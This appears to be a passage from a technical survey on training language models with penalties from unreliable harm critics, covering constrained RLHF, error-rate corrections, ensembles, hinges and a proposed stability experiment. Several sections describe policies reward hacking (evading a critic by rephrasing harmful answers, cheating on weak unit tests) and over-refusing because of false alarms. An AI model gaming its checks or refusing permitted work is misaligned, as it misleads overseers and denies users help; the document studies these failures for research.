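*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) addresses oscillation directly. Many convergence proofs cover only the average of all the policies produced during training, but a developer releases the last one, which may still be oscillating around the solution.

Their method predicts the next change before making it. In the language-model experiment, if $g_k$ is the usual change to the multiplier's logarithm, the optimistic update uses $2g_k-g_{k-1}$ instead. Written for the multiplier itself, with violation $e_k$ and learning rate $\eta$, this becomes

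$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta\,e_k + \eta\,(e_k-e_{k-1}).$$

These changes add up to a running total of violations plus a multiple of the current violation. Optimistic updates to the multiplier are therefore proportional-integral control with $K_P=K_I$, and the last two columns of the oscillation table follow this rule.

Li and colleagues prove that the last policy approaches the solution at a geometric rate if every update is exact and the policy can be any distribution over responses. The proof also needs bounded scores, a reference model that gives every response some probability, and at least one policy that satisfies the constraint by a margin. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a region around the solution, whose size depends on the errors in each update.

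These assumptions rule out the case with 8% false alarms on every response, because no policy satisfies that constraint. With a 60% detection rate, the theorem applies, and the method converges reliably to a policy that can be harmful 8.3% of the time.

Optimistic updates also may not be necessary at ordinary learning rates. In Li and colleagues' example, a policy chooses between two responses, and the standard method oscillates while the optimistic one converges. They use a step size of 0.6 and a KL weight of 0.05. In a linear approximation around the solution, with both updates using the previous values, the standard method also converges if the step size is below about 0.24, because the KL penalty is then enough to damp the oscillations.

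The language-model experiment has the same limitation. Li and colleagues deliberately made the standard method unstable by choosing high learning rates, about five times Safe RLHF's rate for the policy and at least twelve times its rate for the multiplier. At those rates, the optimistic method met the constraint while the standard one degraded. Learned reward and cost models scored the results, so the experiment shows better control of those scores but not necessarily less harm.

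#### High-confidence constraints

A high-confidence constraint deals with uncertainty from sampling. The developer trains the policy, scores a fresh sample of its responses, and accepts the policy only if an upper confidence bound on the average score is below the limit. For $n$ scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives

$$\text{upper bound} = \bar{C} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

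where $\alpha$ is here the accepted chance of error. With a 5% chance of error and 1,000 responses, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a policy needs a measured score below 1.1% to pass a 5% limit. With 10,000 responses, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points.

The test accounts for sampling error but not for bias in the critic. Suppose 6% of a policy's responses are harmful, and the critic detects 60% of them with no false alarms. The policy's expected score is then 3.6%, and with 10,000 responses it would usually pass, with an upper bound of about 4.8%. A larger sample would bring the bound closer to 3.6%, not to the true rate of 6%. If people labelled the fresh sample instead, the same calculation would give a guarantee about the rate at which they label responses harmful, though 10,000 labels are expensive.

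#### Stopping each score at its turning point

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) instead use constraints to limit how high each of several combined reward model scores can go. They set each limit at the point where raising the score further stops improving a separate evaluation, and multipliers set the weights on the scores. The method assumes only that each reward model is useful up to its limit. But it needs an evaluation trustworthy enough to locate these limits, which move when the scores are correlated.

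The example of a harm critic with fixed errors shows why every score needs a limit. As the KL penalty weakened in that example, the share of harmful responses was lowest, at 28%, when the critic flagged about 4% of responses. Suppose a developer adjusts only the harm penalty to keep the flagged share at 4%. With a KL weight of 0.1, the penalty's multiplier settles near 0.38 and the flagged share meets the target, but 42% of all responses are harmful because the helpfulness reward has moved the policy towards harmful responses that the critic misses. To get back to 28%, the developer would also have to hold helpfulness at the value it had when the harmful share was lowest.

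## What makes penalties from unreliable critics safer to use?

A self-adjusting weight responds to a critic's scores, so it can't correct errors in them. Other remedies change the scores, how they enter the reward, or the updates they cause. Each addresses a particular fault, and some make other faults worse.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a critic's errors are random and the developer knows how often they occur, it is possible to undo their average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways to do this for verifiers. Rewritten for a harm critic with detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$, their backward correction replaces each yes-or-no verdict $\psi$ with

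$$\hat\psi = \frac{\psi - f}{d - f}.$$

Suppose a critic flags 80% of harmful responses ($d = 0.8$) and 20% of acceptable ones ($f = 0.2$). Correcting for these error rates turns a flag into a score of 1.33 and the absence of a flag into −0.33. The average score is then 1 for harmful responses and 0 for acceptable ones, as with a perfect critic. In a fixed-weight penalty, this amounts to dividing the weight by $J = d - f$, which also magnifies the critic's noise.

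Cai and colleagues' forward correction needs only the false alarm rate, $f$. It multiplies the update from each response by $f-1$ if the critic flags it and by $f$ if it doesn't. The multiplier averages zero for acceptable responses and $-(d-f)$ for harmful ones, so the expected update points in the right direction. The multiplier equals $f - \psi$, the ordinary penalty plus a constant. Subtracting the group mean would remove that constant, so they skip this step. They also avoid dividing by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel the backward correction when the critic's verdict is the whole reward. When there is a separate task reward, the division cancels the backward correction only if the task rewards in the group are equal.

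In one experiment, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved an average of 20.3% of problems across six mathematics benchmarks. It solved 17.6% after training without a correction, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one.

The error rates may contribute little to these gains. With yes-or-no rewards, applying the backward correction and subtracting a baseline gives the same advantages as subtracting the mean alone, apart from a constant factor. The corrected runs also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the correction.

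#### What happens when the estimates are wrong

Cai and colleagues gave the algorithms incorrect error rates. The backward correction worked well when the rates were too low but got worse when they were too high, because the divisor became too small. The forward correction's performance hardly changed, as we would expect if the error rate it uses only shifts the reward by a constant.

Overestimating the error rates could be worse for a penalty. With the earlier task rewards (1 for an objectionable answer, 0.6 for an acceptable one and 0 for a refusal), the critic with $d=0.8$ and $f=0.2$ works at weights between 0.67 and 3. A developer who wants an effective weight of 1 needs a weight of 1.67. If the developer believes that $d=0.6$ and $f=0.4$, the correction gives a weight of 5, at which refusal earns the most. Assuming a perfect critic would give a weight of 1, which still works.

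To estimate the rates during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected answers to a second model. For a harm critic, the second model would recheck flagged responses. Suppose the critic flags 20 of 100 responses, and the second model overturns 4 of the 10 flags it checks. That suggests 8 of the 20 flags are false alarms, so the estimated false alarm rate is $8/(8+80)$, or about 9%. The calculation assumes that every unflagged response is acceptable, so it can't estimate how many harmful responses the critic misses. With a rule-based verifier and no artificial errors, this procedure plus the forward correction improved average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models.

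Correcting for average error rates can also make systematic errors worse. The accurate critic that flagged half of the good answers to medical questions had an upper limit of 1.2 on its weight for those questions. Correcting a weight of 1 for that critic's average error rates ($d=0.9$ and $f=0.1$) raises it to 1.25, which exceeds the limit and makes refusal the better response.

### Responses unlike the critic's training data

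A correction based on measured error rates doesn't help with unfamiliar responses. Developers can try to detect those responses, keep the policy from producing them, or assume the worst about their scores.

#### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same job. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combined five reward models in two cautious ways. One used the lowest of the five scores. The other subtracted a multiple $k$ of their variance from their average:

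$$R_{\text{cautious}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} R_i - k\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_5).$$

If one model overrates a response and the others don't, either method reduces the benefit of exploiting that model.

One experiment used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, small reward models and a seven-billion-parameter gold model, with a quarter of the training labels wrong. With PPO, cautious ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation but still needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

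For a harm critic, the cautious choice is to use the highest score or add the variance. This catches more harmful responses but produces more false alarms. The table assumes five critics with independent errors, each with $d = 0.6$ and $f = 0.1$, and the same task rewards as before.

| Penalise a response when | Harmful responses flagged | Acceptable responses flagged | Workable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
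| One chosen critic flags it | 60% | 10% | 0.8 to 6 |
| Any of the five flags it | 99% | 41% | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| At least three flag it | 68% | 0.9% | 0.6 to 70 |

Using the highest score nearly eliminates misses but leaves a narrow range of workable weights. A majority vote looks much better, but only because the errors are independent. If all five critics make the same errors, every row of the table matches the first. Their scores are also identical, so penalizing disagreement adds nothing.

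The members of an ensemble are likely to share errors because developers often train them in nearly the same way. The five reward models that Coste and colleagues combined started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data. They differed only in the random initial values of the output layer and the order of the data. If that data contains no dangerous instructions written in code words, all five models may miss such instructions.

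However, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that policies trained against ensembles of four reward models still overoptimised. They attribute this to the models overrating the same unfamiliar responses, a weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues described in 2023.

#### Keeping the policy within the critic's training data

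Dai and colleagues propose an alternative called behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO). It estimates which tokens (words or parts of words) could plausibly come next in the reward model's training data. To do this, the reward model keeps its ability to predict text and learns jointly to score responses and predict the next token.

BSPO gives the lowest possible value to tokens that have no support in the training data, so the policy learns to avoid them. Supported tokens keep their ordinary value unless an unsupported token may follow. A KL penalty, by contrast, penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model even when the reward model gives the new responses high scores.

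In the BSPO experiments, the proxy reward model was more reliable on supported responses, agreeing with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving them and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. The gold score kept rising under BSPO with proxies of three sizes, whereas most alternatives overoptimised. BSPO also avoided overoptimisation at larger KL divergences than a KL penalty did.

BSPO can't correct errors on responses similar to those in the critic's training data. A harm critic's training data contain harmful examples, so if the critic mislabels a common type of harmful response, BSPO still treats that type as supported by the data. The method could also discourage a good answer just because its wording is new. The experiments used one reward model at a time, so they didn't test a separate penalty. BSPO works through PPO's value function, so it doesn't carry over directly to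 GRPO, which doesn't have one.

#### Optimising for the worst plausible reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the true reward has a known correlation $r$ with the proxy on the reference policy's responses. Many rewards fit that description, and the method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

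Let $Z$ be the proxy score, standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let $m$ be its average under the new policy. For a language model that writes one response per prompt, the objective becomes

$$r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - m^2}.$$

Here $\chi^2$, the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1)^2$ over the reference model's responses, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The objective subtracts $m^2$, the smallest movement that could have raised the proxy score by that much, so it penalizes only movement beyond that minimum.

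Suppose the policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation and $\chi^2 = 2$. With a correlation of 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.46 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.4, it could fall by 0.52, so the method would stay with the reference policy.

Liu and colleagues tested their method in five environments, including language-model fine-tuning with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an eight-billion-parameter model as the true reward. The method had better worst-case results than the earlier method it builds on. In the language-model test, an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly and had a lower worst-case return.

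This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the method optimises the worst-case score. In addition, $r$ was chosen by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case return, and the paper states that there is no principled way to choose it. If $r$ is too low, the policy becomes overcautious.

This is a particular problem for harm critics because their correlation with actual harm falls when harm is rare. Consider a critic that flags 80% of harmful responses ($d=0.8$) and 20% of harmless ones ($f=0.2$). If 10% of the reference model's responses are harmful, the critic's correlation with actual harm is 0.41. If only 1% are harmful, the correlation falls to 0.15. The guarantee also requires that the reference model be able to produce every response the new policy produces.

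### Making small scores free

A critic that gives good responses low but nonzero scores can make refusal attractive at a high weight. A hinge prevents this by charging only for the part of a score above a threshold $c$:

$$\psi_c = \max(0,\ \psi - c).$$

Scores below $c$ fall in a dead zone and incur no penalty. Suppose the critic gives acceptable answers an average score of 0.2 and objectionable ones 0.7, the penalty weight is 4, and the task rewards are the same as before. Without a hinge, the acceptable answer receives $0.6-0.8=-0.2$, less than a refusal. With a hinge at $c=0.4$ and every acceptable answer scoring below that, the acceptable answer receives its full 0.6 and the objectionable one receives $1-1.2=-0.2$.

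A hinge also helps with group normalisation, which can magnify small differences between the scores of equally helpful answers. If every answer in a group scores below a threshold of 0.4, all the penalties are zero and the critic has no effect on the update. But if one answer scores 0.41, only that answer is penalised, and normalisation still magnifies its tiny penalty.

The main danger is that harmful responses can also fall in the dead zone and avoid the penalty. If the policy can rephrase an objectionable answer so that it scores 0.39, the answer gets the full reward of 1, whereas without the hinge it would have received a penalty of 1.56. A hinge also does nothing about confident false alarms, such as a good medical answer that scores 0.9. The one direct test with a learned critic, Jiang and colleagues' coding experiment, fits this trade-off, since the hinge preserved more honest solutions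 but allowed somewhat more cheating. Pandit and colleagues' switching penalty applies a hinge to the average score, so it doesn't protect individual responses.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models from Xiaomi, describes a hinge for response length. For each prompt, it takes a chosen percentile of the lengths of successful responses as the reference length $\ell^*$. A successful response of length $\ell$ then loses

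$$X\left[\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\ell/\ell^{*} - 1 - \delta}{s-\delta},\,0,\,1\right)\right]^{\gamma},$$

where the clip function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. The tolerance $\delta$ sets the dead zone, $s$ is the excess length at which the penalty stops growing, $X$ is the largest possible deduction, and $\gamma$ controls how gradually the penalty rises.

With $\delta=0.2$, $s=1$, $X=0.5$ and $\gamma=1$, a response 10% longer than the reference receives no penalty, one 60% longer loses 0.25, and one at least twice as long loses 0.5. The penalty applies only to prompts that the policy solves often enough, which leaves room to explore harder ones. A harm critic could use the same penalty shape, and the cap would limit how much reward a single false alarm could remove. But the MiMo evidence is about length rather than a learned score, and the report doesn't isolate the effect of the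 tolerance.

### Choosing the balance between safety and helpfulness

Normalising each score separately puts the scores on a common scale, and a multiplier adjusts the weight during training. Neither method uses direct judgments about which response should receive the higher total reward.

#### Fitting weights to rankings

The rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues do use such judgments. The total reward is $R_{\text{tot}} = R + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$, where $R$ is the helpfulness score and the $\phi_i$ are the small scores based on the grader's verdicts. The fitting procedure chooses the weights $w_i$ by comparing pairs of responses whose correct order is known. If $a$ should rank above $b$, the loss for that pair is

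$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a)\big).$$

This loss is zero when the better response's total score is at least 1 higher than the other's. It is also called a hinge loss, but unlike the penalty hinge, it doesn't exempt small critic scores from the penalty during reinforcement learning. Because the total includes the helpfulness score, fitting the weights adjusts for that score's scale and biases.

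Rankings can enforce both limits on a penalty weight. Take the same task rewards and a critic that gives the acceptable answer 0.1, the objectionable one 0.9 and the refusal 0. Ranking the acceptable answer above both others gives a total loss of

$$\max(0,\ 1.4-0.8\lambda) + \max(0,\ 0.4+0.1\lambda),$$

which is smallest at $\lambda=1.75$, well inside the workable range of 0.5 to 6.

But the fit can miss the correct weights when their range is narrow. If the critic's scores are 0.3, 0.6 and 0, only weights between 1.33 and 2 rank the answers correctly, yet the loss is the same at every weight from 0 to 4.67. This happens because the required lead of 1 is too large for rewards on this scale. A lead of 0.1 would select a weight of 1.67.

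Mu and colleagues fitted the weights in a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low ranking error. They then compared three PPO models in a blind evaluation by researchers on their team.

| Safety training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests that the model didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond helpfulness data | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety rankings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
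| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The human rankings had caused a more serious failure in an earlier run, in which the model got a perfect safety score but refused every safe request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to the reward model's training data, which had too few examples where refusing a safe request was ranked low. Weights fitted to rankings without such examples would have the same problem.

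Smaller, less accurate graders also led to more refusals of safe requests, while safety stayed about the same. The fit uses a fixed set of synthetic responses, so it can't show whether the ranking will remain correct after the policy changes.

#### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI used a different reward for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply a helpfulness score $h$ by a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1:

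$$r = h\,s.$$

The safety score is 1 for a response that fully complies with the content policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for a minor one. A response can count as helpful if it completes the task, or if it explains a refusal well and offers a safe alternative.

Multiplying helpfulness $h$ by the safety score $s$ removes the need for a penalty weight. This is equivalent to subtracting $h(1-s)$ from helpfulness, so a safety violation lowers the reward more when the response is more helpful. The safety score also cannot make a useful answer's reward lower than an empty refusal's, because the reward is never negative and an answer with no helpfulness receives zero.

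The two designs tolerate different errors. Suppose $s = 1-\psi$, with the same task rewards and yes-or-no verdicts as before.

| Critic | Subtracting a penalty | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| $d=0.4$, $f=0.1$ | Works at weights from 1.33 to 6 | Fails: objectionable answers earn 0.60 and acceptable ones 0.54 |
| $d=0.9$, $f=0.6$ | No weight works | Works: acceptable answers earn 0.24 and objectionable ones 0.10 |

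Multiplying suits a critic that rarely misses harm, even if it has many false alarms. It doesn't suit a critic that often misses harm, because multiplying leaves no penalty weight to raise. False alarms can still make the policy too cautious. For example, if a refusal with useful alternatives has a helpfulness score of 0.3, it beats the 0.24 in the second row.

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise similar models, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. Safe-completion training improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and it was about as safe on other requests. Its safe responses were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale when requests were malicious. But safe-completion training also included new examples of good responses before reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't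 isolate the effect of multiplying scores instead of subtracting a penalty. Yuan and colleagues also didn't vary the safety model's error rate.

### Limiting excessive negative updates

Penalties can also destabilise training by adding too many negative advantages. A negative advantage makes the sampled token less likely but doesn't specify what should replace it. *MiMo-V2.6* warns that too much negative pressure can make the policy's choices increasingly random.

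The MiMo method penalises the tokens where a fault occurs, such as an invalid tool name, instead of the whole response. The flagged tokens get an advantage of zero if the response has a positive advantage, and their advantage is multiplied by $\kappa > 1$ if it has a negative one. The method then rescales the other tokens so that the positive and negative totals for the batch stay the same.

Suppose responses with an advantage of −1 contain 1,000 tokens, of which 100 are flagged, and $\kappa=2$. The flagged tokens contribute −200 instead of −100, so the method multiplies the advantages of the other 900 tokens by 0.89 to keep the total at −1,000. For responses with an advantage of +1, if 100 of 1,000 tokens lose their advantage, the other 900 get 1.11 each.

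Caps keep this rescaling from becoming extreme. If half of the 1,000 negative tokens are flagged and $\kappa=3$, preserving the total would require multiplying the others by −1, which would reward them. A minimum multiplier of 0.5 keeps them negative, but the total goes from −1,000 to −1,750. The cap therefore allows extra negative pressure that the method is supposed to prevent, most likely when the critic flags too much. Rebalancing also doesn't correct mistaken flags, so a false alarm still penalises good tokens.

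Xiaomi used these controls in training a model with about a trillion parameters, but the report doesn't test them separately. When it compares more and less stable runs, it is evaluating a grader that redistributes rewards among successful programs. The penalties also aren't all learned, because the software can use either handwritten rules or a model as a judge. A program can easily check for many of the faults, such as malformed tool calls.

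### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Fault | Remedy | Strength of evidence | Known limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | Correct for estimated error rates | Moderate for verifiers, though changes in normalisation may explain the gains | Overestimated error rates make the weight too large; systematic errors remain |
| Unfamiliar responses | Ensemble with a cautious score | Mixed; early success, weaker results later | Members that share an error give no protection |
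| Unfamiliar responses | Behaviour-supported regularisation | One study with a model as the gold judge | Doesn't correct errors on familiar responses |
| Unfamiliar responses | Optimise against the worst correlated reward | One study in five environments, one with a language model | The correlation is hard to choose, and a low value makes the policy overcautious |
| Small scores on good responses | Hinge | Weak; a few runs with a learned critic | Harmful responses below the threshold cost nothing |
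| Hand-picked weights | Fit weights to rankings | Fairly strong; human evaluation, but from one company | Needs an accurate grader and examples of bad refusals |
| Hand-picked weights | Multiply helpfulness by safety | Moderate for the whole training method; no separate test of the product | Can't compensate for a critic that misses too much |
| Excessive negative updates | Cap and rebalance advantages | Weak; large-scale use without a separate test | False alarms still penalise good tokens, and caps can break the balance |

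## How can one test whether a critic's penalty is destabilising training?

A run that collapses under a heavy penalty might have collapsed anyway. The cause could be the critic's false alarms, the size of the penalty weight, the normalisation, or a software fault unrelated to the penalty. These need different remedies, and the most reliable way to tell them apart is to change one thing at a time on a task where a program can check the answer.

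### A task with exact labels

The arithmetic task from the keyword experiments of Egashira and colleagues suits a small laboratory, and the code is public. A program generates sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so it can supply unlimited new problems and check every answer. Each training step used only 64 problems, with four responses to each. True accuracy and error rates came from those same 256 responses, with no need for separate test responses.

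Those errors were in the main reward, so testing a critic's penalty requires adding a separate penalty to the task. Suppose the task reward is 1 for a correct answer, but also 1 for any response containing "Certainly", the keyword that made learning plateau without collapsing. The critic penalises this keyword, which stands in for harm or cheating because it raises the task reward without improving the answer. A blank answer earns 0 and stands in for a refusal. The gold reward is 1 for a correct answer without the keyword and 0 for anything else.

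The critic is a small classifier trained to recognise the keyword. This is easy, so the classifier should be almost perfect, and the laboratory then adds errors by reversing some of its scores. Four things vary:

- The penalty weight is 0, 1, 3 or 10.
- The critic catches 90% of responses with the keyword, and its false alarm rate is 10% or 30%.
- The false alarms are either random, so that they affect blank answers too, or tied to a feature of the response, so that they affect only attempted answers.
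- GRPO normalises the task reward and the penalty either separately, before adding them, or together, afterwards.

The weights come from the formula for the workable range. If the policy solves a share $p$ of problems, an honest attempt earns $p - \lambda f$ on average, a response with the keyword earns $1 - \lambda d$, and a blank answer earns 0. With false alarms tied to attempted answers, the honest attempt earns the most at these weights:

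| Critic | Policy solves 50% | Policy solves 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | above 0.5 | above 0.1 |
| 10% false alarms | 0.63 to 5 | 0.13 to 9 |
| 30% false alarms | 0.83 to 1.67 | 0.17 to 3 |

A weight of 1 should work with every critic, and a weight of 10 is too high for both flawed critics. A weight of 3 should work when the false alarm rate is 10%, but at 30% it should favour blank answers, at least until the policy solves nearly all the problems. If the false alarms are random, blank answers have no advantage and there is no upper limit on the weight.

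The sums should be easy enough for the model to solve about half of them at the start. Egashira and colleagues started with a model that solved about 20%, and at that level no penalty weight works if the false-alarm rate is 30%.

For the runs with separate normalisation, the laboratory has to convert these weights to the standardised scale. If the task rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the critic flags 30% of responses, a weight of 3 becomes 2.75.

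### Controls

The runs with a penalty weight of zero show whether training is stable without any penalty. Three further controls use the same weight as the failing run.

One test replaces the classifier's score with the exact label, which makes the critic perfect. If training collapses with the flawed critic but not with the perfect one, the critic's errors are necessary for the collapse. The strength of the penalty can't explain the difference, because at the same weight a perfect critic discourages the penalised keyword more strongly than a flawed one.

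A shuffled penalty keeps the flawed critic's scores but assigns them at random among the responses to the same prompt. The mean and spread of the scores within the group stay the same, but no response can reliably avoid the penalty. If training collapses under the shuffled penalty, this suggests that the penalty's size and noise are responsible. However, the shuffled run develops its own policy, which the critic may flag more or less often than the original. The laboratory can avoid this problem by recording the original run's penalties at each step and shuffling those instead.

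The rule-based penalty starts from the exact label and adds the same errors that the laboratory added to the classifier. Comparing the two penalties isolates the effect of using a learned model. The rule has only the errors the laboratory chose, but a classifier may also give small scores to good answers or have weaknesses that the policy learns to exploit.

| Where training collapses at a weight of 10 | Most likely cause |
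|---|---|
| Flawed critic and matching rule only | False alarms that make blank answers pay |
| Flawed critic only | Something specific to the learned scores |
| Flawed critic and shuffled penalty | Noise from a large penalty |
| Flawed and perfect critics | The weight, even without errors |
| Every run, including those with a weight of 0 | Something other than the penalty |

### What would refute the claim

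Before training, the laboratory should write down what counts as a collapse, so that it isn't tempted to choose a definition that fits the resulting curves. One definition is that the average gold reward over the last 100 steps is less than half of its best earlier 100-step average.

If over-weighting the critic's penalty causes the instability, runs should collapse more often at a weight of 10 than at a weight of 1, with everything else equal. If runs at a weight of 1 or 0 collapse just as often, the claim is wrong for this task. A stricter prediction is that the dangerous weight depends on the critic's false alarm rate. A weight of 3 should be safe when the rate of false alarms tied to attempted answers is 10% and unsafe when it is 30%. If training is equally stable at both rates, the explanation based on the workable range of weights is wrong, even if a weight of 10 still destabilises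 training.

Runs that normalise the combined reward can't show on their own whether the penalty is destabilising training, because normalisation can cancel the effect of the penalty's weight. If changing the weight affects stability when the reward and penalty are normalised separately, but not when they are normalised together, this cancellation is the likely reason, and the combined runs don't show that heavy penalties are safe.

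### How many seeds are enough

Suppose one run in five collapses. The chance that three runs all look healthy is $0.8^3$, or 51%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse, the laboratory needs the smallest $n$ for which

$$1 - 0.8^{n} \geq 0.95,$$

which is 14.

| Share of runs that collapse | Chance that three seeds all look healthy | Seeds for a 95% chance of seeing a collapse |
|---|---|---|
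| 50% | 12.5% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |

Small studies of stability are common. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to PPO meant to prevent collapse. Its main comparison had one run per method on each task. In a separate check with three runs per method, the paper's method never collapsed and the strongest alternative collapsed twice. If the choice of method made no difference and two of the six runs were bound to collapse, both collapses would be among the alternative's three runs 20% of the time.

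Showing what caused a collapse also takes more runs than observing one. If two settings have 14 runs each and one has no collapses, the other needs at least four collapses for Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, to give a one-sided p-value below 0.05. If the second setting's true collapse rate is 20%, the test gives such a result only 30% of the time, and raising that to 80% takes 33 runs per setting. If the true rate is 50%, 14 runs per setting are enough 97% of the time.

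The grid has 25 settings, counting a weight of 0 once, so 14 seeds for each would take 350 runs. The laboratory could do fewer runs by trying every setting once or twice, choosing the few comparisons that matter, and repeating those with many new seeds. The first runs shouldn't count towards the final test, because the laboratory used them to choose the comparisons.

A null result also needs enough runs to be informative. If none of 33 runs at a penalty weight of 10 collapses, the 95% upper limit on the collapse rate is 9%, which rules out a rate of one in five. With only three runs, none of which collapses, the upper limit is 63%.

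### What to log and how to read it

| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | Falls while the training reward holds or rises | The policy is exploiting an error in the task reward or the critic |
| Refusal rate on harmless prompts | Rises | False alarms are making refusal pay |
| Entropy | Drops towards zero | The policy has become narrow, for better or worse |
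| KL from the reference model | Keeps growing after the gold reward has peaked | Further training mostly exploits errors |
| Penalty's share of the advantage | Approaches 100% | The task reward has little influence |
| Groups with equal task rewards | Become more common | The critic determines more of the updates |
| Multiplier, if there is one | Climbs to its cap, or cycles | False alarms exceed the limit, or the controller oscillates |
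| Critic's accuracy on new responses | Detection rate falls | The policy has found responses that the critic misses |

No single measurement is enough. Entropy, the policy's average uncertainty about the next token, falls both when a model becomes reliably correct and when it always leaves the answer blank, for example. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on it as a sign that training is healthy.

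The penalty's share of the advantage needs a definition. If $S = R-\lambda\psi$ is the net reward, its variance within a group splits exactly into a part from the task reward and a part from the penalty. The penalty's share is

$$\frac{-\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(\psi,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}.$$

In the earlier example, where the penalty has a weight of 5 and the critic flags 10% of responses at random, the penalty accounts for 2.25 of the net reward's variance of 2.5, or 90%. This share can exceed 100% or fall below zero when responses with higher task rewards also tend to receive larger penalties.

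Groups with equal task rewards become common even in successful training, so a rising count isn't a bad sign by itself. The log should include a separate count of these groups in which the critic's scores differ, because the critic can determine the whole update only in those.

The multiplier can fall because the policy is doing less harm or because the critic is missing more of it. Distinguishing the two requires labels from a source other than the critic.

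In the arithmetic task, those labels take no extra work to get. For a real harm critic, people or a more reliable model must periodically label a fresh sample of the policy's responses. If the actual false alarm rate is 10%, a sample of 200 acceptable responses estimates it to within about 4 percentage points. Misses are harder to measure because harmful responses are rare. If 1% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 200 contains about two, too few to estimate a detection rate. Prompts designed to provoke harmful answers provide more examples, but the detection rate on those may differ from the rate on ordinary prompts.

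### Comparing a flawed scorer with a repaired one

Developers can compare a real critic with a repaired version, though they can't choose the real critic's errors. Zhang (2026) did this for unit tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, with a preregistered plan.

The tests came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass all of them. A related project, MBPP+, provides about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 250 problems for 400 steps. In one group of runs, the reward came from the original tests, and in the other it came from the extra tests. Both groups used the same problems, settings and five seeds. The evaluation used 292 other problems, with eight attempts at each, and always included extra tests like those in MBPP+.

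Zhang planned to treat the original tests as no worse in practice if the 95% upper bound on the loss in accuracy was below 1.5 percentage points. The measured loss was 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75, although these weak tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. The small loss is more convincing because the evaluation probably favoured the models trained on the extra tests, as it scored them the same way their training had.

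A check that needs little compute predicted, before training, where the errors would occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model, took those that passed the original tests, and calculated the share that failed the extra tests. Across problems, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewards that later went to programs failing the extra tests. On the problems the check marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

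A developer could run the same check on a harm critic. The reference model would write several responses to each prompt, and a trusted labeller would mark the acceptable ones. If the critic flags a large share of the acceptable responses on a topic, that topic is likely to push the policy towards refusal.

The registration also records that Zhang planned to begin only after a hand check of 24 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, but 8 of the verdicts depended on faults in the tests. A replacement check failed when the evidence overturned the labels of 6 of 20 programs labelled as wrong. Zhang then required any further check of this kind to have a calculation showing that a sound labelling method would pass it at least 80% of the time. A later audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests found that only 47.6% were definitely wrong. Many of the others had failed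 because of faults in the extra tests, which shows that gold labels can be much less reliable than they appear.

Errors occurred in similar places in two other model families. To check whether 400 steps were enough, Zhang trained new models from both families for 800 steps, with three seeds per group, and found no sign that the policy was increasingly exploiting the weak tests. The runs had an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps in one family, but would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points over the whole run in the other.

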